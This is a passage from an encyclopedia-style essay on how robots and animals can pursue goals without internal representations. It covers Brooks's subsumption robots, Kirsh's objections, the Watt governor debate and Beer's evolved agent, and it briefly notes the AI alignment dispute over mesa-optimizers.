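# Agency without internal representation: subsumption robotics, enactivism and implicit goals

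## What does it mean to act for a goal without representing it?

Agency without internal representation is the idea that a machine or an animal can act competently towards a goal without a model of its surroundings or a record of the goal itself. The idea took shape in robotics in the mid-1980s, when Rodney Brooks and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began building mobile robots from simple links between sensing and movement. Philosophers developed a related position called enactivism, the view that cognition is the activity of a living body in its surroundings. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have disagreed over whether a trained system must represent a goal internally before it can pursue one dangerously.

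The thermostat is the standard example. People say that it "tries" to keep a room warm, and this description predicts its behaviour well, but that doesn't settle whether it has a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) describes two camps. John McCarthy and Daniel Dennett ascribe goals and beliefs to a system without specifying what inside it corresponds to them, while Jerry Fodor and Ned Block hold that a system has a goal only if it represents that goal internally. Part of this disagreement is about what "goal" means, and a definition can settle that part. The rest is about what particular machines and animals have inside them, and what they can do without an internal representation of a goal.

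### The picture under attack

Around 1970, the obvious way to build a robot was to give it a description of its world and have it reason over that description. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Californian research institute SRI, worked this way, as did the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks's 1991 survey and manifesto, named this design the sense-model-plan-act framework. The robot senses its surroundings and builds a two- or three-dimensional model from the readings. A planner then uses the model, without consulting the actual world, to produce a plan for reaching whatever goal the operators have set, usually including a path. Finally, the robot carries out the plan.

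By Brooks's account, all three robots were painfully slow, even though they ran on the largest computers of their day and in rooms that engineers had prepared for them. They used most of their computing time for perception and model-building, and little for planning and acting. Changes in their surroundings were a worse problem than slowness. The sun was the only thing that moved in the Cart's world, and the moving shadows were enough to make the Cart misjudge its own position.

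Brooks was arguing against the framework, so we should expect him to emphasize its failures, and its slowness on 1970 hardware does not show that models are unnecessary. The framework is also still in use. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes current systems that learn a predictive model from video and robot data and plan with it while they act.

### The terms

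A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something else and that the system uses for that reason. In a car's fuel tank, a float sets a voltage that controls a warning light. The voltage stands for the amount of petrol, and the engineers connected the light to it for that reason. The rings in a tree's trunk closely match its age, but nothing in the tree uses them, so they represent its age to a forester but not to the tree. Dennett (1981) likewise says in *Brainstorms* that an inner state represents something within a system because of its function there.

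An old worry about internal representations is that each one needs an inner viewer to understand it, who needs further representations, and so on without end. Dennett answers with the example of a computer, in which a command to dig "goes straight to the shovel" after some switching, without anyone inside having to understand it.

*Content* is what a representation represents as being the case, and it can be true or false. If the float sticks at the halfway point and the level then changes, the voltage still has the content that the tank is half full, but that content is now false.

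Something is *explicit* when it is held in an identifiable state that other parts of the system can read. The address a driver types into a navigation unit is explicit, since the route planner and the screen both use the same entry in memory. Something is *implicit* when it is present only in how the whole system is built or behaves. For example, the rule that traffic keeps to the left is implicit in the position of a British car's steering wheel. Beliefs can also be implicit, as in Dennett's example that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. Practically everyone believes this, but it is hardly plausible that anyone worked it out in childhood and stored it.

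A *world model* is internal information that can be used to predict how actions will affect the environment. A navigation unit's road map and traffic figures are one example, because the unit can use them to predict the arrival time for a turning the car has not taken. Zhu defines the term more widely, as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, and remarks that even a rule for choosing actions can be regarded as implicitly containing a model. If the term is read this widely, hardly any competent learner would lack a world model, and the definition alone would settle the dispute.

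*Search* means generating several candidate actions or plans and choosing among them by a score, as the navigation unit does when it compares routes by travel time. A *heuristic* links a situation to an action without comparing outcomes, as when a driver follows every sign for the town centre.

A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. A commuter's whole routine for getting to work, including what to do when the bridge is closed, is a policy. Zhu writes it as

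$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g),$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, $g$ is the task, and the policy $\pi$ gives a probability for each possible next action $a_t$. Nothing in the definition fixes how the mapping comes about. A bundle of heuristics is a policy, and so is a planner that searches through a world model, and the two might choose the same action in every situation that anyone has tried. The task $g$ appears as an input because Zhu wants one policy to serve many tasks. A policy for a single fixed task can do without it, and then the formula no longer mentions an end at all.

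Nobody has to write a policy by hand. A neural network is a large mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, its weights, and it can turn a camera image into a steering command. To train it by reward, engineers let it act, score the results, and run an algorithm that nudges the weights so that actions followed by high scores become more probable. In Zhu's notation the aim of training is

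$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

the highest expected total of the rewards $r_g$ that the agent collects over $T$ steps, each depending on the state $s_t$ of the world and the action taken in it. The reward function belongs to the training procedure. The finished policy receives the history and the task, and no rule of training obliges the network to keep a copy of the reward function inside it. It may do so, or it may hold only habits that earned reward in the past.

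Most of the later argument depends on two terms. A *represented goal* is an end that the system stores and consults when it chooses what to do, such as the address in the navigation unit. An *implicit goal* is an end that a system reliably brings about although no part of it stores that end. For example, a cheap robot vacuum cleaner might drive straight until it bumps into something, turn through a random angle and drive on. After an hour or so it has covered most of the floor, although it has no map or list of clean patches and nothing in it records that the floor ought to be clean.

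Behaviour guided by a represented goal can look the same as behaviour that isn't, and psychologists have a test for telling them apart. A rat learns to run to water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, psychologists count that as evidence of a represented goal; if it keeps going there, they attribute the behaviour to habit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use the test to illustrate what they consider perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, that a goal combines immediately with new knowledge about the world.

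Goals also combine in a way that behaviours do not. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows one good route to a big cheese by way of a small blue one, and another by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send the rat down the middle, past both small cheeses. If the rat instead combines the two goals and then works out a route, it gets all three cheeses. So a represented goal is useful in new situations. The water test is still weaker than it looks, because a heuristic such as "after two dry visits, go elsewhere" would pass it.

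Researchers can also look inside a neural network. Sen Sharma and colleagues searched a code-writing language model for goals, counting a state as a goal only if it forms before the action begins, can be carried out by different means, and lasts while the action is under way. They found that a small set of the network's components encodes the next sub-task before the model has written any of it.

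### The program that wanted its queen out early

The best-known example of a program acting on an aim it does not store comes from Dennett's chapter "A Cure for the Common Code?". The chapter reviews *The Language of Thought* (1975), in which Fodor argued that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations in the head. The designer of a chess program had complained to Dennett about a rival program, saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because lesser pieces can attack a queen that comes out early, so an opponent could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none was roughly equivalent to "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from computations about other things.

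Dennett does not explain where the tendency came from, but a simple scoring rule could produce it. Chess programs commonly compare moves by scoring the positions that result. Suppose the score includes a bonus for every square that a side's pieces can reach. A queen in the open reaches more squares than any other piece, so moves that bring her out will tend to score well in the opening, even though the rule contains no instruction about when to move the queen.

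The program acts on its queen rule in actual games, so, as Fodor saw, the rule can't be dismissed as a merely potential belief, like those people have about zebras and overcoats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the language of thought gives the usual defence of inner sentences, which separates rules from data. No computer can hold all its rules as data, because some have to be built into the wiring before anything can run. Someone who believes in inner sentences can therefore accept that the queen rule is implicit and insist only that the data, such as the positions of the pieces, be explicit.

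The defence seems sound, but it limits what the example can prove. Dennett's program is full of representations, and it may have stored some further goal, such as a high score, and searched for moves that reached it. Strictly, the designer ascribed to it a belief about what it should do rather than a wish, though either would predict the same moves. The example still shows that a description in terms of an aim can be accurate and useful when no part of the system stores the aim. Dennett expected the same of animals. Even if a hamster's choices fitted the calculations of an ideal reasoner, he did not believe that its brain would have to contain the formulae.

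### Four claims in one slogan

"Intelligence without representation" can mean at least four things:

- (a) the system has no central world model;
- (b) the system has no explicit goals;
- (c) the system has no representations of any kind;
- (d) basic minds have no content.

Enactivists use "basic mind" to mean a mind that works without language, such as an insect's or a baby's. They also count much of what adults do, like catching a ball, as the activity of a basic mind.

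A system can have an explicit goal without having a world model. A digital thermostat doesn't predict what an hour of heating will do to the room, but it stores a target temperature of, say, 20 degrees and compares the measured temperature with it. Conversely, a flight simulator can predict how an aircraft will respond to every movement of the stick, but it has no goal of its own.

A system without explicit goals can still have representations. An automatic emergency brake keeps a running estimate of the distance to the car ahead and brakes when the gap is too short for the closing speed. The estimate is a representation, and dirt on the sensor can make it false. But such a device doesn't store the goal it serves, which is to avoid a collision.

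The bumping vacuum cleaner is a fair candidate for a system with no representations at all, though one could object that its bump switch represents the wall. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) raises the same doubt about Allen, the first of Brooks's robots of this type. Allen had no model to plan or reason with, but the states of its logic gates depended on the world, and one could say that they represented it. Even if the vacuum cleaner has no representations, nothing follows about bees or babies, and a bee may still see a flower as nearer than it is. Claim (d) is about basic minds in general, so no single machine can establish it. Someone who holds (d) can also accept any amount of machinery in the bee's head that varies with the flower and steers the flight, and deny only that any of this machinery is true or false of the flower.

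These differences determine what counts as evidence. A world model and an explicit goal are both representations, so a system that satisfies (c) also satisfies (a) and (b), but a system can satisfy both (a) and (b) without satisfying (c). Finding a map inside a robot or a rat refutes (c) for that system but leaves open whether it stores a goal.

Brooks defends (a) and (b), the philosopher Anthony Chemero argues for something close to (c) as a way of doing cognitive science, and Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, the leading radical enactivists, defend (d). Many readers took Brooks to hold (c), and he had given them some reason to. He called his most famous paper "Intelligence without Representation", and a historical review of the same name quotes his line that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for the bulkiest parts of an intelligent system. Brooks rejected that reading outright.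 In *Intelligence Without Reason* he repeats that he wants no explicit representations of goals in the machine, but he allows representations that are partial models of the world.

The alignment dispute is mainly about (b), since both sides can agree that large neural networks represent many things. They disagree about whether the danger comes specifically from a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for outputs scoring high on an objective it explicitly represents, or whether a large enough set of learned heuristics could do comparable harm without a stored objective. Calling something a "goal" does not settle this question for either side. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), for example, uses the word even for some goals that nobody has ever defined or stated and that an observer can only infer from behaviour.

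## How did Brooks's robots pursue ends without a map or a stored goal?

Allen was a wheeled robot about 17 inches across and 30 inches tall, with a ring of twelve sonars, two cameras and a radio link to the computer that did most of its processing. By early 1986 it had spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology without hitting anything. Brooks (1986) described its controller in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* and called the design a subsumption architecture.

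### Layers, wires and messages

A sense-model-plan-act robot could do nothing until every stage of its controller worked. Brooks instead divided the controller into layers, one for each thing the robot should be able to do. In his robot Allen, the lowest layer makes the robot avoid contact with objects, the next makes it wander, and the third makes it head for distant places. Each layer runs from the sensors to the motors, so engineers can test the lowest one on a working robot, then add the next without changing it.

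A layer consists of modules. Each module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a small number of states and follows fixed rules for moving between them. Eight states were enough for every module in Allen. In one state a module might wait for a message or a timer, and in the next it might compute a value from its inputs and store it or send it on. Messages travel along wires that the designer connects in advance from outputs to inputs. Each input holds only the latest message, and messages are often lost because a new one arrives before the module has read the old one. The modules share no memory, and none is in charge of the others.

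Higher layers take control by overriding messages. In *suppression*, a wire from a higher layer taps into the input of a module below, and for a fixed time the module receives the higher layer's message in place of its usual ones. In *inhibition*, the wire blocks a module's output for a fixed time without replacing it. The lower layer keeps running throughout and gets no signal that its messages are being blocked or replaced. In the later version that Brooks (1990) describes in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, an override lasts only two clock ticks of about 0.04 seconds each, so a higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If the higher layer fails, the lower layer's commands reach the motors again within a tenth of a second and the robot still avoids obstacles.

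### Allen, layer by layer

Allen's sonars take twelve distance readings every second. A module called Sonar throws out the invalid ones and arranges the rest as a map of the obstacles around the robot, by direction and distance. Another module, Feelforce, treats every obstacle on this map as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that falls off as the square of the distance, and adds the pushes together:

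$$\mathbf{F} = -k\sum_i \frac{\hat{\mathbf{u}}_i}{d_i^{2}},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to obstacle $i$, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_i$ is the direction towards it and $k$ is a constant. Something half a metre away therefore pushes sixteen times as hard as something two metres away. If the total is large enough, the Runaway module sends a command to turn and move off in the direction of the push. Separately, the Collide module halts the robot whenever there is an object straight ahead. With only this layer running, Allen found an open space and stayed there until somebody came near. Two people together could herd it through doorways.

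The second layer adds a module, Wander, that picks a new heading about every ten seconds. Another module, Avoid, treats this heading as one more force, adds it to $\mathbf{F}$ and sends the result to the motors, suppressing Runaway's commands. Collide runs as before.

When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module in the third layer called Whenlook stops the wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Brooks intended to find corridors with the cameras, but the vision program wasn't ready, so he used a sonar routine instead, which usually picked the most distant point in the room. A module called Pathplan then receives the target as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. Pathplan sends headings to Avoid in place of Wander's, while another module, Integrate, adds up the wheels' movements so far.

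Suppose a person steps in front of Allen when it is halfway across the room. The robot accepts no new heading while it is moving, so at first only Collide can react, and it halts the motors. Once the robot is idle, Pathplan uses Integrate's record of the distance covered to send a heading for the rest of the journey. Avoid adds the push from the person to this heading and, unless the person is exactly in line with the target, the sum points to one side. Allen moves in that direction, the push weakens as the robot passes the person, and the next headings bring it back towards the target. Brooks saw people cause detours like this, and Allen still reached the place it had originally picked, but no module registers that there is a person or that the robot is making a detour.

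Sometimes a sonar error put the target on the far side of a wall. Allen then drove up to the wall until the pull of the target and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. Because Avoid ignores very small forces, the robot stopped. After a few seconds, Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and started a search for somewhere else to go. Allen could therefore recover from a failure without any module diagnosing it.

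The evidence for all this is a few hours of operation, and Brooks notes that the moving obstacles had been careful to move slowly.

### Herbert and the drinks cans

Herbert, a later robot than Allen, collected empty drinks cans from people's offices. It located the cans with a laser rangefinder, picked them up with an arm and used a compass to bring them home. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes its controller as more than 40 independent behaviours spread over 24 processors. Allen's modules sent each other messages, but according to Brooks, Herbert's behaviours did not communicate with each other internally. Each one took input from sensors and passed its output to a network that determined which commands reached the motors.

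The behaviours in Brooks's robot Herbert coordinated through their effects on the world. The can-finding behaviour drove Herbert until its arm was in front of a can, but it sent no signal to the arm. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and began to move the arm when the wheels stopped turning. Sensors on the arm then found the can and guided the hand until it had a finger on either side. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the arm then pulled back. Because each step depended only on what the sensors detected, a person could put a can in Herbert's hand and the arm would retract with it, just as if Herbert had found the can itself.

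An ordinary program would record in memory that the robot had reached a can, and that record could be wrong. Stopped wheels can't go out of date like a record, but they can be ambiguous, since a robot may also stop because a chair is in the way. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, quotes a group that tried the subsumption architecture and ran into this problem. The group found that very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts, and that communicating through the world was useful in only a few cases.

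Gat also writes that Herbert was very unreliable and that there is no record of it ever retrieving a can from start to finish without error. Gat designed a rival architecture and so is not a neutral judge, but also calls Herbert's abilities impressive even by 1998 standards and says that no later robot built purely on subsumption had matched them.

### Where was the goal?

In his paper "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks wrote that each layer has its own "implicit purpose". The machine does not need explicit goals for some process to choose between, and only the observer attributes central control to it. A historical review also titled *Intelligence without Representation* quotes him as writing, "There are no choices to be made." He thought the state of the world largely determines what the robot does.

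Squirt, a 50-gram robot from the same laboratory, has two control layers. The lower layer moves it in a spiral until its light sensor detects a dark place, where it stops. The upper layer then monitors two microphones. If there is a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, Squirt drives straight towards the source of the noise, and the lower layer takes over again to find a new dark place. Over time, according to Brooks, Squirt gravitates towards the centre of activity. The centre of activity is an implicit goal because Squirt approaches it even though neither layer stores it.

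Allen is a harder case because it stores a goal. The 1986 paper calls the angle and distance that Pathplan receives a "goal specification". Pathplan steers by them, compares them with the running total from Integrate and stops when the robot is close enough. Allen therefore consults the stored goal when choosing what to do next, so the goal is represented. Allen also steers by an internal record of its movement where it might have used its surroundings to correct its course. If somebody lifted Allen in mid-journey and put it down a metre to the left, its wheels would not have turned, so Integrate would add nothing to the total and Allen would finish about a metre to the left of its target.

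Pathplan's target is hard to reconcile with Brooks's ban on explicit goals, although Allen's sonar map is the kind of partial model that he allowed in 1991. Brooks might reply that the target belongs to a single module and that no central process ever picks it from a list. That is true, and nothing in Allen stores the larger ends of exploring the room and staying clear of obstacles. But this reply defends a narrower claim, that the robot has no *central* goals.

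Brooks also built the robot before he ruled out internal representations. In 1986 he considered map-making crucial and wrote that a robot must model the world in three dimensions. His list of future layers included one to build a map and plan routes, and another to plan changes to the world. Gat observes that the 1986 paper presents subsumption, at least ostensibly, as an extension of the sense-model-plan-act framework rather than a departure from it.

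### Tasks that the surroundings do not settle

The best-known philosophical reply to Brooks is *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991). Kirsh concedes that a surprising amount of intelligent activity may be *situation-determined*, meaning that what a creature can perceive is enough to settle what it should do. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. You can tell whether a piece fits by looking at it or trying it, and a correct piece never spoils a later move, so you don't have to think ahead.

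Some activities depend on information that can't be sensed at the moment of acting. To make tea for guests, you have to get out enough cups, saucers and biscuits and boil enough water before you start pouring. Something like Herbert's machinery could do the pouring and stirring, but the right number of cups depends on people who may be in another room. Kirsh also lists activities that require predicting what other people will do, taking precautions against dangers that are not yet in sight, following a new recipe or taking advice.

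Kirsh also doubts that these robots could transfer a skill. If a robot recognizes a drinks can by a streak of red and a shiny circle, its grip will not work on a coffee cup. Engineers can add a layer for cups and another for each new object, but the robot still has no access to what cans and cups have in common as things to pick up.

The objection most relevant to goals concerns managing many desires at once. In a robot like Brooks's, fixed wiring determines which desire takes priority. Kirsh compares this to opening the fridge and choosing based on what is there and which appetite is strongest, where hunger always outranks thirst and thirst always outranks concern for appearance. But a household robot that makes midnight snacks would have to balance taste, comfort and diet, and no fixed ranking of these is right every time. Kirsh argues that a system has to represent its desires in order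 to weigh them against each other or put one off until tomorrow.

When people told Brooks that his robots could not do some particular task, he replied that nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, and that it is equally unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. He argued that his approach should be allowed to develop gradually, as its rivals had. This is a fair answer to impatient critics, but it doesn't address Kirsh's reasons for thinking that more layers of the same sort would not be enough. Kirsh is defending only concepts, by which he means representations that can be combined into thoughts about objects. He remarks that the wires in Brooks's robots already carry signals that vary with things in the world. Whether those signals are representations is a separate dispute.

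Brooks had argued that AI research should be founded on mobile robots. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A program that works inside an operating system or a database also acts in a real environment, and researchers can build and experiment on it much more cheaply. At the University of Washington, work on such a program for UNIX had led to research on planning with incomplete information and on mixing planning with action. This suggests that Brooks's emphasis on real environments, which many people found persuasive, gives no reason by itself to abandon plans, though it doesn't prove that his approach could not scale up. The difficulties of robot vision and movement may have made plans look worse than they are.

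### Toto's landmarks

Kirsh wrote his paper in 1987 and revised it in January 1988. Soon afterwards, Maja Matarić programmed a robot called Toto at MIT. Toto met part of Kirsh's challenge by building a map out of the same sort of parts as the other robots. It had twelve sonars and a compass. Its lower layers followed walls and avoided collisions, and an intermediate layer recognized types of landmark, such as walls, corridors and cluttered areas.

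Above these was a set of identical behaviours, each available to stand for one landmark. When Toto came across a new landmark, an unused behaviour stood for that place from then on. Behaviours for neighbouring landmarks formed links with each other, producing a network in the shape of the building. The behaviour for the robot's current location became more active than the others, so Toto had both a map and its own position on it.

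To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button on the robot. This activated the behaviour for that destination, which sent a signal from neighbour to neighbour until it reached the behaviour for the landmark where Toto was. Toto then headed for the neighbouring landmark from which the signal had arrived. If the destination was two landmarks away, for example, Toto went first to the one in between. No part of Toto ever contained the whole route. Brooks reports that Matarić later added expectations about which landmark should come next, so that Toto could find its place on the map again after getting lost, and then a rough estimate of position from the compass.

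Toto shows that a subsumption robot can act on things it can't currently sense. This answers the suspicion that such robots could not use maps, and it covers a small part of Kirsh's list, though not tea-making or taking advice. It also makes Brooks's claim about goals harder to maintain. An identifiable state, the activity of one behaviour, specifies the destination, and the rest of the network responds to it. If someone presses a different button, the same links guide Toto to a different place, with no relearning. A system with a represented goal behaves this way, and psychologists look for the same thing in the rat when they move the water.

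Brooks seems to have accepted some of this. In the abstract of a survey of the new robotics, he wrote that recent work had demonstrated "representations, expectations, plans, goals, and learning" without central or symbolic representations. On this account the robots have goals, and Brooks disagrees with traditional AI about where those goals are and what form they take.

### What robotics kept and what it dropped

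According to Gat, roboticists adopted Brooks's fast reactive layers and then put a planner back on top of them. One complaint about subsumption was that higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change near the bottom could force engineers to redesign everything above it. Tooth, a small robot finished in 1989, avoided this by having its higher layers send advice to the lower ones without overriding them. It collected Styrofoam cups and took them to a light bulb dozens of times without failing, but someone had to rewrite its program to give it a different task.

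Around 1991, three groups independently arrived at nearly the same solution. Their robots had a controller that linked sensors to motors in tight loops, and a slow planner. A sequencer connected the two by choosing which behaviour the controller should run. One of the designs came from Connell, who had programmed Herbert.

Gat distinguishes the three parts by what they store. The controller keeps almost nothing, the sequencer keeps a record of the past, and the planner keeps predictions about the future. Brooks had wanted to store as little as possible because stored information can go out of date. But sensors fail too. A smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away from the robot, making the wall seem to vanish. A robot that keeps a record of the wall from a moment ago will then do better than one that relies on the latest reading.

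Brooks was scornful of hybrids like these. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, he wrote that the reactive part improved their performance a little but only postponed the point at which the reasoning part would reach its limits. By 1998, however, Gat could call the three-layer design the de facto standard.

Current research has replaced much of the hand-wiring with training. A policy trained on demonstrations or rewards can go straight from camera images to motor commands, which is close to what Brooks wanted, and Zhu agrees that learning such a policy does not necessarily involve an explicit model of the world. But Zhu also describes *world-action models*, which learn to predict and to act together. They rely on a simple fact about probability. With the history $h_t$, task $g$ and action $a_t$ as before, and $o_{t+1}$ for what the robot observes after acting,

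$$p(a_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g).$$

The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is a world model, so a network that learns the left-hand side learns both. Brooks saw models as a slow, fragile stage between sensing and acting. But in these systems the same training can produce both the model and the actions, and a robot may either plan with the model or act without consulting it. Whether a competent policy has to contain a model anyway is partly a mathematical question.

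The symbol $g$ marks another change, from robots with a fixed purpose to robots that take orders. Allen had no input for orders and needed none, because its builders had fixed its purpose when they wired it. Toto needed buttons to receive its orders, and the three-layer robots needed a way to change tasks without a new program. A robot that accepts new tasks has to store the current one while working on it.

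## Do such machines and animals represent something after all?

Whether the signals inside robots like Allen and Herbert represent anything depends partly on what counts as a representation and partly on what the signals do. Philosophers have debated this mainly through a simpler machine, the steam engine governor. Tim van Gelder's 1995 paper "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" made the governor their standard example by using it as a model of how a mind might work without representations.

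### The steam engine's governor

A steam engine that drives several looms should turn at a steady rate, but the supply of steam varies and the load increases whenever someone connects another loom. James Watt dealt with this by adapting a device from windmills. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing, and a linkage narrows the steam valve as they rise. The engine therefore gets less steam when it speeds up, which slows it again, and more steam when it slows down.

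Van Gelder gives this equation for the angle $\theta$ between the arms and the vertical:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the speed of the engine, $n$ is the gearing between engine and spindle, $g$ is the strength of gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ is a friction constant. The first term pushes the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third damps their motion. At a constant speed the arms settle where the first two terms cancel, which happens when

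$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,(n\omega)^2}.$$

Arms half a metre long rest at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 54 degrees when it turns 55 times a minute. Each working speed has its own resting angle, but the speed changes while the arms settle because the arms move the valve, which changes the speed.

For contrast, van Gelder imagined a governor that works in steps. It measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve, moves the valve, and starts again. This device stores a number for the desired speed and uses it on every cycle, so it represents its goal. Watt's governor stores no such number, and the speed at which the engine settles depends on the weight of the load, the length of the arms and the shape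 of the linkage.

A steam engine with a centrifugal governor doesn't always settle at the same speed. If someone connects another loom and leaves it running, the engine needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. This requires the governor's arms to hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly than before. The drop is small, but Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, concludes from it that the governor cannot hold an engine at a precise set point, and prefers to describe it as matching the supply of steam to the demand. This suggests that an observer who ascribes an implicit goal to a machine can get the goal slightly wrong.

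Van Gelder and his critics disagree about whether the angle of the Watt governor's arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder denied that it does. He accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for some other state of affairs and so lets a system respond appropriately to it. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, argued that the angle does this.

Engineers explain the governor without using the word "representation", and van Gelder took this as a sign that the idea adds nothing to the explanation. Bechtel replied that the engineers rely on the idea whether or not they use the word. The speed of a flywheel can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added arms whose angle changes with the speed and can move the valve. To understand the machine, a person has to grasp that the angle registers the speed. Van Gelder also pointed out that a mere correlation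 between angle and speed would not make one represent the other. Bechtel agreed, but argued that in the governor the angle also has a user, the linkage, which sets the valve according to the angle. Watt built it that way because the angle indicates the speed.

Van Gelder then questioned the correlation itself. The arms take time to move, so their angle lags behind the speed whenever the speed is changing, and meanwhile the valve responds to the outdated angle. Bechtel thinks this shows only that the angle is sometimes a little wrong, as any representation can be. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's point that a radiation alarm which has given only false alarms still represents radiation leaks, because that is its function.

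Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. The reason he considered deepest was that angle and speed continually determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel thought the angle could represent the speed even though each affects the other, and he seems to be right. A compass still shows a ship's heading when the helmsman uses it to keep changing that heading.

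The definition that counts the voltage from a petrol tank's float as a representation also covers the angle of the governor's arms, so Bechtel is right under that definition. This matters little, though, because he and van Gelder agree about every part of the governor and would predict its behaviour from the same equation, so no measurement could decide between them. Having a representation also doesn't give the governor a goal, because the angle stands for the engine's actual speed and no part of the machine stands for the speed its owner wants.

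### An agent that catches circles

Bechtel could appeal to what Watt intended, but nobody had any intentions for the individual parts of the simulated agent in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003). A search procedure modelled on natural selection set the agent's connections. Circles and diamonds fall towards the agent one at a time, and it slides left or right to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds.

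Its eye consists of seven rays that fan out over 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, the sensory neuron for that ray receives an input, which is stronger the closer the object is. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another, and these drive two motor neurons. Each neuron $i$ has a state $s_i$ that changes according to

$$\tau_i\,\frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j + b_j)\big) + I_i.$$

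The input $I_i$ comes from the sensors. The sum combines the outputs of the other neurons, each multiplied by a connection weight $w_{ji}$. The function $\sigma$ keeps every output between 0 and 1, and the gain $g_j$ and bias $b_j$ adjust how readily a neuron responds. Without input from the sensors or other neurons, a neuron's state fades gradually, at a rate that depends on the time constant $\tau_i$, so what the agent saw a moment ago still affects what it does now.

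The search procedure scored each network on 24 trials, by how close the agent finished to the circles and how far from the diamonds. Seven of the fourteen runs produced an agent that averaged over 90%. The best agent averaged 99.83% on the 24 trials and 97.08% on 10,000 new ones with random starting positions.

This agent first moves until the object is in the centre of its view, then sweeps from side to side beneath it. Under a circle the sweeps get smaller and end in a catch. Under a diamond the agent eventually makes a large movement away. Beer tested shapes with some of the diamond's corners missing and found that the agent relies mostly on width. It avoided anything with a corner on either side. It switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 units, compared with 30 for the circle and about 42 for the diamond.

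To look for a moment at which the agent decides, Beer switched a circle to a diamond, or the reverse, at different points in the fall. The agent's final response flipped several times as the switch came later, so the agent was committed to catching at some moments and uncommitted again afterwards. Beer also held objects still at fixed distances. At fairly close range the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond, as it normally does. When the objects were closer still, it centred itself under the diamond and avoided the circle. This reversal is not a failure at the agent's task, which never includes motionless objects. But if the agent had stored the object's category and a response to go with it, holding the object still at a closer distance should not have reversed the response.

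Beer found a pattern in the joint motion of network, body and object rather than a stored category. He plotted three of the system's 16 variables (the object's height, its sideways position and the output of one interneuron) and saw the 24 trials form two bundles of paths that wind around each other. For circles, the bundles run together in the middle, and the agent catches the object. As Beer gradually changed the shape from a circle to a diamond, the bundles unwound and ended further and further apart. The plots also explain an odd error. The agent often catches shapes that are almost diamonds because the partly unwound bundles happen to collide for those shapes.

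Beer reports finding no circle detector, no corner detector and no sign that any combination of interneurons stands for width. These findings come from one agent, and he had not yet checked whether others evolved on the same task work the same way. But one agent is enough to show that sorting objects into two kinds doesn't require an internal label for each kind. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, value Beer's models for showing that behaviour people expected to depend on internal representations need not do so.

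Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to this research, thought it left something out. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, he imagines a child doing the same task as Beer's agent, but as a video game. She may move the wrong way and know at once that it was a mistake, even though she can't stop her hand in time. Beer's agent has no such gap between judgement and movement, because its movements are the only judgements it makes. Clark suspects that a system which really knew the difference between circles and diamonds would have inner states that code for it, which is a testable prediction about systems other than Beer's.

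### Crickets, ants and flies

Brooks's early aim was to build robots as competent as insects. In the 1990s Barbara Webb, who builds robots to test explanations of animal behaviour, built one modelled on a cricket. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards a male's song. Webb's robot used one mechanism to recognize the song of its species, locate the source and steer towards it, where an engineer might have used a separate mechanism for each task.

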